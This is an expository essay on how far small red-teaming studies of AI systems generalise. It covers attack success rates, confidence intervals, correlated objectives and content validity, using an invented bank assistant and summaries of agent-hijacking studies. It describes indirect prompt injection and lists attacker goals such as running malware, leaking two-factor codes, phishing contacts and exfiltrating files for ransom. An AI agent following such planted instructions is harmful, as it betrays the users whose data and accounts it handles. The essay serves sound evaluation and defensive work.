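# How far small red-teaming studies of AI systems generalise

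## What does a red-teaming study measure?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what makes it misbehave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Everyday usage is looser. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, switching strategies, to get it to do those things.

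Red teaming used to produce mostly qualitative findings, such as a list of flaws and how to trigger them, but it increasingly produces a rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main AI, language-processing and human-computer-interaction venues and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Its search may have missed industry reports, where the proportion could differ. Such a rate often comes from testing one attack method, one kind of deployment and a few dozen attacker goals. People then use it to judge the system's safety, but whether that is justified depends on what the rate measures.

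### An invented study of a bank's assistant

In an invented example, a bank runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and can start a transfer. The bank hires a team to attack the assistant.

The *target* is the assistant, including the version of the language model, the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the assistant), the tools it can use and any safeguards around it. The *domain* is customer support at a bank, with its particular users, tools and data.

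The team writes 40 *objectives*, each a specific harmful outcome, such as revealing another customer's balance or waiving a fee that the assistant has no authority to waive. It uses the same *attack method*, or general way of pursuing objectives, for all 40. In this multi-turn method, the attacker works towards the goal over several messages and never asks for it outright. The team makes one *attempt* per objective, where an attempt is one run of an attack on one objective. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program or a model, then classifies each attempt as a success or a failure. This team's judge is a single language model. It classifies 6 attempts as successes, so the *attack success rate* (ASR) is 6/40, or 15%.

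Every objective here got exactly one attempt, so the 15% is both a share of objectives and a share of attempts. The two shares can differ when objectives get several attempts, and the literature is not consistent about which one the ASR measures. Wan and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that the evaluator accepts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name is misleading and that ASRs report the share of attack goals that the attacker reached.

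### From six successes to a verdict

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, separate three claims that people run together when they cite such a number.

"Six of these 40 attempts succeeded, according to this judge" is a *descriptive* claim. It summarises what happened and is hard to dispute. "About 15% of such attacks on the assistant would succeed" is an *inferential* claim, because it covers attacks that the team never ran. "The assistant is unsafe" and "the assistant is safe, since it withstood 85% of attacks" are both *evaluative* claims, and it is a little worrying that the same results can be used to support either one.

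They use a clinical trial as a comparison. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment prolongs life is an inference about patients in general, and calling it superior also requires a judgement about side effects, cost and access, which survival data can't settle.

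The ASR counts every success equally, so the bank needs information that the study did not collect to judge whether 15% is acceptable. That rate may be tolerable if the six successes were small fee waivers, but if they were transfers out of other people's accounts, even 1% would be a disaster.

### What the rate is an estimate of

The inferential claim is weak because the word "such" doesn't specify which attacks the fifteen percent refers to. Statisticians use the term *estimand* for the quantity in the wider world that a measured rate is meant to estimate. A study can report a clear estimate without defining its estimand.

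A study usually has more than one possible estimand. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), which deals with ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. In the bank example, the narrow estimand is how often this attack would work on the same 40 objectives if the team ran it repeatedly. The count need not be 6 each time, because language models vary from run to run. The broad estimand is how often the attack would work on similar objectives that the team did not happen to write. Uncertainty about the broad estimand is larger because it also includes the variation from which objectives ended up in the set. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

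With one attempt per objective, the bank cannot tell how often each objective would succeed if repeated. Six objectives might succeed every time and the other 34 never, in which case the bank has six particular holes to fix. Or all 40 might succeed about 15% of the time, in which case the bank has a general weakness and chance determined which six succeeded.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand using what they call a *probabilistic threat model*. They wrote it for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests), but they regard the approach as broadly applicable. The threat model has three components, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criteria $s$ specify precisely which responses count as harm, and the paper treats $s$ as an ideal ruling, such as an expert applying the company's policy would give. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ covers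 the goals that attackers pursue and their relative frequencies. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ governing the attack are the attacker's resources, information, access and constraints.

Write $R_G$ for the assistant's response when an attacker pursues goal $G$ under conditions $\mathcal{C}$. The estimand for a study like the bank's is then

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(R_G; G) = 1 \,\right].$$

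In words: draw a goal at random from $\mathcal{D}$, attack once under $\mathcal{C}$, and ask whether the outcome counts as harm under $s$. The probability of a yes is $\alpha$. What the bank has in hand is

$$\widehat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} J(R_i; G_i) = \frac{6}{40},$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on objective $G_i$. Each component of the threat model has a stand-in:

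| Component | In the world | In the invented bank study |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria $s$ | What the bank's policy, properly applied, counts as harm | The verdicts of one language model |
| Goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | All that attackers want from the assistant, weighted by how often they want it | 40 objectives that the team thought up |
| Conditions $\mathcal{C}$ | The methods, knowledge and patience of real attackers | One multi-turn method, one attempt each |

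A gap can occur in any row. The judge may get verdicts wrong, which biases the rate. The middle row is in some ways harder to deal with, because the team wrote the 40 objectives instead of drawing them at random from a population. Unless the team also said what population the objectives represent, there is strictly speaking no $\mathcal{D}$ that the 15% describes, and each reader will assume a different one.

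A study can also measure the wrong estimand accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a judge could apply it almost without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. The evaluative claim therefore needs its own argument, even when the inference is sound.

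Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the company APIsec, that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, how they score the responses, what kind of attacker they assume and how they choose their samples. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same, so the bank's 15% describes the model and the test conditions together.

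### Ways to stretch the result

People who cite the 15% will want it to cover more than that arrangement. They can stretch it in at least four directions.

- To other objectives. If the team went after balances and fees, the result is about balances and fees, and fraudulent transfers are a separate question.
- To other attack methods. The team used patient conversation. Someone else might reword a forbidden request, or hide instructions in a document that the assistant reads.
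- To other domains. The bank's engineers may use the same underlying model to write code, with different tools and different data, and be tempted to cite the customer-support figure.
- To other versions of the target. The supplier updates the model, a manager edits the system prompt, someone connects one more tool. Customers see the same assistant under the same name.

The claim "The assistant is 85% secure" involves all four moves. Comparisons involve them too, though less visibly. Comparing this year's 15% with last year's 25% assumes that both numbers estimate the same thing. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version of the argument, concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. According to the 2026 paper, a comparison is legitimate only if the two estimands are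 worth comparing and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

None of these generalisations is wrong in itself, since a result from one domain may well hold in another. But each needs support from evidence or argument other than the 15% figure.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the bank finds the result too unreliable and pays for 4,000 objectives, up from 40. Whether this helps depends on what made the result unreliable.

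Random error comes from which objectives happen to be sampled. A different 40 objectives of the same kind might have given 4 successes or 9. For $n$ independent objectives with a true success probability $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.15$, that is 5.6 percentage points with 40 objectives and about 0.6 points with 4,000, so a hundred times as many objectives reduces the error only tenfold. Confidence intervals reflect only random error.

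Mismatch is a difference between what the team sampled and what the claim is about. To continue the invention, say that half of real attackers want account data and half want transfers, and that the attack works on 15% of the data objectives but 45% of the transfer objectives. The estimand $\alpha$ is then 30%. The team, however, wrote only data objectives. Its expected squared error has two parts:

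$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\widehat{\alpha} - \alpha)^2\right] = (p - \alpha)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Only the second part of the expression contains $n$. The typical error (the square root of the whole expression) is 16.0 percentage points with 40 objectives and 15.0 with 4,000. Making the study a hundred times larger reduces the error by only one point, and the larger study is arguably more dangerous because its estimate of 15% looks exact.

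Kaur considers the extreme case in which a test finds no harm in $n$ draws from $Q$, the distribution of test inputs. This result bounds the harm rate under $Q$ but not under $P$, the distribution in deployment, because all the harm could come from inputs that almost never occur under $Q$ but almost always occur under $P$. Bounding the harm rate under $P$ requires an assumption that links $P$ to $Q$, however large the sample. Kaur therefore lists "statistical sufficiency" (enough data) and "distributional validity" (the right data) as separate requirements. Chouldechova and colleagues make much the same distinction between reliability and validity, and say that validity is their main concern.

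It is hard to say how large the mismatch is in practice. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users of chat models. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But as Kaur acknowledges, ordinary users are not attackers, so a good attack benchmark should look unlike ordinary traffic. Measuring the mismatch would require comparing the benchmarks with a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

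### Two real studies

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, described a test of *agent hijacking* in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and it reads emails, files and web pages as it works. In a hijacking, also commonly called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material and the agent follows them. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The test's design is still worth knowing, although the model is now outdated.

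CAISI built on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source red-teaming framework with four simulated environments: a workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack-style messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. Each environment has *user tasks*, the legitimate jobs a user gives the agent, and *injection tasks*, the attacker's goals. A test case pairs one of each, so that the agent encounters the attacker's planted instructions while working on the user task. A program then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved by inspecting the state of the environment, for instance whether the money moved.

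The first version had 629 test cases, made by crossing 40 user tasks with 6 injection tasks in the workspace, 21 with 5 in Slack, 20 with 7 in travel and 16 with 9 in banking. The 27 injection tasks correspond to the objectives in the bank example. The framework has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the same four environments to test 13 models.

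CAISI repaired bugs in the framework and added three new kinds of injection task: running a malicious program on the user's computer, sending out the user's data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to the user's contacts. It then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace user tasks, tested them on held-out workspace user tasks, and then tried them in the other three environments. The split that CAISI describes is between user tasks, so it tests whether an attack still works when the agent is doing a different job, but not whether it works for an attacker with a different goal. For five injection tasks, CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times.

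The other study is far larger. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that competitions are useful because real adversaries keep inventing attacks and tailoring them to the target, and participants can do the same.

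They worked on 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as shopping or home-automation services, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified a user task, a place for the injection and one target action. In nearly all of them, the attack also had to stay hidden, meaning that the agent's final message gave the user no hint of it. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually graded the message.

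The conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, though they had to succeed within a single turn of the agent. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some received more attempts than others. The Arena's ASR divides successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging, so it is a different quantity from the bank's share of objectives. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

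The attempts average more than 6,600 per scenario, so chance has little effect on the overall rate across these particular scenarios. But the Arena has only about as many objectives as the invented bank study. It has 41, and the published rates are based on 37 of them because the organisers excluded the four from an opening round.

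## What can a few dozen objectives show?

Forty objectives is an ordinary size for a red-teaming study. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), commonly used jailbreaking datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Published evaluations often use only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts.

A set this small can mislead because it has too few objectives or because it has the wrong ones. The effect of having too few is easier to work out. For now, we assume that the bank's team drew its 40 objectives independently and at random from all the goals that attackers have, and that its judge makes no mistakes. Neither assumption is realistic, but together they give the best case for generalising from the study's results.

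### How uncertain is the 15%?

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ objectives is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The normal-approximation formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal curve. For 6 successes in 40, the formula gives a 95% interval of 3.9% to 26.1%.

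The formula is flawed because it computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is itself uncertain. When the observed rate happens to be too low, the standard error is usually too low as well. With one to three successes in 40, the lower end of the interval falls below zero. With no successes, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 40 failed attacks don't prove that the assistant is invulnerable.

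If the true rate is 5%, the team has a 13% chance of seeing no successes ($0.95^{40}$), in which case the interval misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates, each containing 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval.

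The Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed at $p$ instead of at $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 6 of 40, the 95% Wilson interval is 7.1% to 29.1%. The upper end can be checked directly. If the true rate were 29.1%, the standard error would be 7.2 percentage points, so the observed 15% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. A Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand also runs from about 7% to 29%.

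The bank can't tell from its study whether its assistant fails 7% or 29% of the time, and it would probably make different decisions in those two cases.

### When every attack fails

Suppose instead that all 40 attacks had failed. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{40}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

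With $n = 40$ the bound is 7.2%. For larger samples it is approximately $3/n$, because taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this shortcut, the *rule of three*, in 1983. For the bank it gives 7.5%.

An assistant that gives way to one attack in 14 could therefore still produce a clean result on 40 objectives. Kaur asks how often a target with a known flaw would pass, and calls this the probability of *false certification*. It equals $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the harm rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, Kaur reports a probability of 59.4% for AdvBench and 73.1% for StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts. The formula reproduces both figures and gives the rest of the table.

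| Test set | Objectives or prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bank study | 40 | 7.2% | 67% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |

The harm rates are assumed rather than measured from any model, and the calculation treats the prompts as independent. But the difference between the last two columns is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error in both. A few hundred prompts will usually reveal a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests but miss one that occurs once in a thousand. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts in the first case and 2,995 in the second. Kaur uses such figures to argue that safety benchmarks are informative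 about common harms, and derives an "evidential ceiling", a limit on how far any single result can shift belief.

Forty objectives are too few to reliably detect even the common harms. If an assistant had a 1% failure rate, the bank's study would find no failures two times in three.

### Comparing two targets

The bank may care more about choosing between two assistants than about the rate itself. Suppose the team's attacks succeed on 6 of 40 objectives against the first assistant and 12 of 40 against the second, so the second looks twice as vulnerable.

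If the team used a fresh set of 40 objectives for each assistant, the two results are independent samples. The pooled rate is 18/80, or 22.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{40}\right)} = 0.093.$$

The observed difference of 0.15 is 1.6 standard errors. The usual 5% significance level requires 1.96, so the bank can't rule out chance. It also can't conclude that the assistants are equally safe, because a 95% interval built from the two Wilson intervals ranges from the second assistant being 3 percentage points less vulnerable than the first to 32 points more vulnerable.

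The bank can do better by attacking both assistants with the same 40 objectives and comparing the results one objective at a time. Objectives on which both assistants fail, or both hold, say nothing about which is weaker, so the comparison depends on the disagreements. If the assistants are equally vulnerable, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the exact p-value comes from counting tosses. The totals of 6 and 12 can arise in several ways:

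| Only the first assistant failed | Only the second failed | Both failed | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0.24 |

In the top row, all six disagreements point the same way, which would happen with probability $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.03$ if each direction were equally likely. A single disagreement in the other direction would make the result lose significance at the 5% level. A reader with only the two totals cannot tell which row applies, so a report that compares targets needs to publish the result for each objective.

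Pairing usually helps, because objectives that are easy against one model tend to be easy against another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free" for this reason. But in the bottom row, where the assistants have entirely different weaknesses, the paired test is less decisive than the unpaired one.

The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. If two assistants' true rates were 15% and 30%, testing each on an independent set of 40 objectives would give a significant result only about 37% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% power would take about 120 objectives per assistant.

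Power is much lower when harm is rarer. Kaur assumes that one model produces harm on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, and simulates how often a test would detect the improvement. The power is 22.6% with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench. A standard approximation gives similar values, 24% and 20%, and exactly matches Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. Power is low because on AdvBench's 520 prompts the worse model would produce about five harmful responses and the better one two or three, and no analysis can reliably separate counts that small.

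AdvBench can show that a harm rate is below 1%, but not that a new model has halved that rate. Developers often want to make the second claim, which takes far more data to support.

### Forty objectives, ten attempts each

Repeating an attack takes less work than inventing a new objective, so the bank's team might try each of its 40 objectives ten times and report a rate out of 400. But those 400 attempts aren't independent, because an objective achieved once is more likely to be achieved again.

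Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts on the same objective, $m$ the number of attempts on each, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result. The variance of one objective's average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

If the $m$ attempts at an objective were uncorrelated, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/m$. Correlation multiplies this variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With ten attempts per objective and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 400 attempts carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. At a rate of 15%, the margin of error is then about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±3.5 if the correlation is ignored.

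More attempts soon stop helping, because as $m$ grows the effective sample size approaches a limit of $40/\rho$, which is 80 here. If the six successful objectives succeed on every attempt and the rest never do, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample size stays at 40 for any $m$.

These figures apply to the broad estimand, the rate on objectives like these. Repeating attempts helps much more with the narrow estimand, the rate on these same 40 objectives, because the choice of objectives then adds no uncertainty. With the same numbers, 400 attempts would measure that rate to within about 2.5 points.

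Large studies have the same problem. AgentDojo's original 629 test cases came from 27 attacker goals, so each goal appears about 23 times. If results for the same goal had a correlation of 0.5, the 629 cases would be equivalent to about 52 independent observations. The Arena's 272,000 attempts covered 37 counted scenarios, so at the same correlation they would be equivalent to at most 74. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation could be much lower. Test reports seldom give it. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found none that reported how its results depended on one another.

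Correlations also differ widely between tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on ordinary benchmarks, with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error, so nine questions gave about as much information as one independent question. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

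The adjustment Miller recommends relies on the correlations in the data, which is a problem when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were still too narrow when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

An older disclosure shows how easily a report can leave its unit of analysis unclear. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. According to the card, the model was tested on 328 held-out prompts and gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If those cases are counted as 4 of 328 prompts, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four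 flagged prompts could include 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. The card doesn't give the total, though it mentions that about half the responses to one flagged prompt were affected.

### Objectives written from a template

Different objectives can be near-copies too. A team might write "reveal another customer's balance", then create three more objectives by replacing the balance with the address, the phone number or the last five payments. A defence that stops one of the four will probably stop the others. Beyer and colleagues note that most prompts in AdvBench have a highly repetitive structure.

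Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score on school mathematics varies when many of the problems share a source. A small model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems from these. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each.

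The ordinary 95% interval had nearly the same width with 10 templates as with 100, but it contained the true score in 51% of draws with 10 templates and 99% with 100. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so by the design-effect formula, 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated problems.

Sharing a source doesn't always matter this much. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical system, the correlation between tasks from the same project was under 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

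Both are tests of ability, and it is an open question whether attack objectives behave more like the mathematics problems or the programming tasks. If the bank's team wrote five versions of each of eight templates, and the versions were as alike as Qiu's mathematics problems, its 40 objectives would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. If the versions were more like the programming tasks, little information would be lost.

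The bank's own results can provide an estimate of this if they cover enough templates, but not if they cover only one. Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from a single project and calculated an interval by resampling whole projects. The interval never contained the true score, because a sample from one project contains no information about how projects differ.

### Clark's argument

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert H. Clark described a general form of this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Psychologists of language would test many people on a few words and then draw conclusions about language in general. They allowed for the chance that other people might respond differently, but not that other words might give a different result.

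*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the argument with two experimenters. One believes that people perform a task better on nouns than on verbs, and the other the opposite. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and runs the experiment. If words vary enough in difficulty, both can get statistically significant support for contradictory conclusions. Each result is evidence about the particular words tested, but the experimenters' claims were about all nouns and verbs.

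Both experimenters treated the words as a *fixed effect*, as though the words tested were the only ones that mattered. Clark argued that experimenters who want to generalise beyond the test items must treat them as a *random effect*, a sample from a larger population, and count the variation between items as part of the uncertainty.

The same thing can happen to the bank. Suppose it wants to know whether attackers succeed more often at getting account data than at getting fee waivers. The team writes five objectives of each kind and tries each one 100 times. Suppose also that, across all the objectives an attacker might try, both kinds have the same average success rate of 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between objectives.

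A test that treats the 500 attempts on each side as independent has a standard error of 2.9 points, so any gap above 5.7 points counts as significant. But chance differences in which five objectives ended up on each side produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The test would therefore give a false positive roughly two times in three, when it should do so one time in twenty.

The error can be this large in less artificial settings. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments like Clark's in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976). In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

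Research on language has since moved to *mixed-effects models*, which estimate the effect of interest and the variation between items together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses them to re-evaluate GSM-Symbolic. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because the conclusion should cover all the items and wordings that might have been drawn. It treats the choice of model as fixed, because evaluators usually pick a model on purpose and want to know about that one.

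There are two reasonable objections to applying Clark's argument everywhere. First, the correction can miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found that tests which allowed for variation in both people and words became very conservative when the words differed little. Second, the items are sometimes the whole population. If the bank's regulator forbids exactly ten outcomes and the bank tests all ten, it has no further outcomes to generalise to and should treat the ten as fixed.

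Most red-teaming studies aren't in that position, since nobody who tests an assistant against 40 objectives believes that attackers have only those 40. Meeting the requirement set by Clark's argument is then necessary but not sufficient. A mixed-effects model estimates how much objectives vary using only the ones in the study, so it can't account for a kind of objective that nobody wrote down. Miller's framework treats the questions as a random sample from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". If a team made up its 40 objectives, the most plausible population is the set of objectives that the same team would make up on another day.

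### How the objectives got there

Researchers choose objectives for practical reasons, and those reasons can push the rate up or down. Beyer and colleagues list several reasons for using only part of a dataset: limited computing resources, an interest in harder examples, and the wish to drop low-quality prompts. Many papers document the selection poorly or not at all, so two studies can name the same dataset but report on different objectives. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small and noisy test can still serve as a proof of concept, but point out that anyone who later wants a fair comparison may have to rerun every earlier method on the new subset.

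Ease of scoring probably also influences which objectives a team writes. A program can easily check whether money left an account, but not whether the assistant talked a customer into an unsuitable loan. A team that wants clear results will tend to write objectives like the first and leave the second kind out of its 40 objectives, even if those failures harm customers more.

Some objectives don't describe a harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, depending on the model, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. This could mean that the models were very unsafe, or that much of the content was harmless. The prompts on adult content, for example, included a request for tips on using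 adult dating apps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly permissible. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* help with something prohibited, such as writing campaign material for particular groups, but gave too few details for it to do so. A model could answer yes and ask for more details without producing any campaign material. Llama 3, the model whose answers they reviewed, refused the one request they judged a clear violation.

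Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and described it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's prohibition. If the audit is right, that rate is too high. Only eight of the ten prompts can produce a violation, even if every borderline prompt counts, so the rate cannot exceed 80%. If only the clear violation counts, the maximum is 10%.

The audit covers only one category in detail, and other readers might draw the borderline elsewhere. But anyone can audit a few dozen objectives this way in an afternoon. Measurement theorists call the property in question *content validity*, meaning the test items properly represent what the test claims to measure.

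A related problem arises when a study compares categories whose prompts differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that a model may face the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. If it does worse on hate speech, the reason could be the harder prompts and not the model. The bank's comparison would have the same problem if its team wrote crude objectives for fee waivers and ingenious ones for account data.

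### What an average conceals

Even when every objective describes a real harm, averaging them can hide what matters most. CAISI looked separately at five injection tasks from its tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. In the mildest task, the agent had to send a harmless email to a stranger. In the others it had to:

- download and run a malicious program;
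- send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger;
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the evidence, and send the user a ransom demand.

Some tasks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. The malicious program was among the most successful, and it was also one of the most dangerous because it can enable many other attacks. File theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason, since it would do much more damage than a harmless email.

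The 57% also depends heavily on which five tasks CAISI included. The five rates add up to 285%, so removing a task that always succeeded would lower the average of the other four to 46%, and removing one that never succeeded would raise it to 71%. This is no criticism of CAISI, which presented the five as an illustration, but the same problem affects any small set whose average someone quotes as *the* success rate.

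A figure closer to what the bank needs would weight each objective. If attackers pursue objective $k$ with relative frequency $w_k$, succeed with probability $\alpha_k$ and cause damage $c_k$ when they do, the expected damage per attack is

$$\sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k\,c_k.$$

The plain ASR sets all the $w_k$ equal and all the $c_k$ to 1. A red-teaming study estimates only the $\alpha_k$, so the $w_k$ and $c_k$ have to come from elsewhere. The bank can roughly estimate the cost of a fraudulent transfer or a leaked balance. The frequencies are harder to obtain, because they depend on what attackers want.

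Public benchmarks don't supply those frequencies. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary users' queries, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries on two measures of the distance between sets of text. Each benchmark may still be a good sample of some kind of attack, but probably not the same kind, so a rate from one is weak evidence about the other. A bank's own fraud reports and server logs provide some evidence, but they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

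## Does a result from one attack method hold for others?

The bank's team used one multi-turn method for all 40 objectives. That method's 6 successes and 34 failures support different conclusions about methods the team didn't try.

A successful attack shows that an attacker can break the assistant in that way, even if other methods fail on the same objective. When an attack fails, a different method or more effort with the same one might still have succeeded. So if the judge's verdicts are right, a capable attacker could achieve a success rate of at least 15% on these 40 objectives, and possibly far more.

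One success doesn't show that an attack is reliable. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the Arena, and many failed, even against the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

An attack's failure can support a wider conclusion if there is an independent reason to expect other methods to fail too. For example, some agents fix their plan of action before they read any outside data, so text planted in that data cannot add a step. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, left such designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. That confidence comes from how the agents work. Testing alone, the researchers argue, can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". However, these designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

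### The average attack and the best attack

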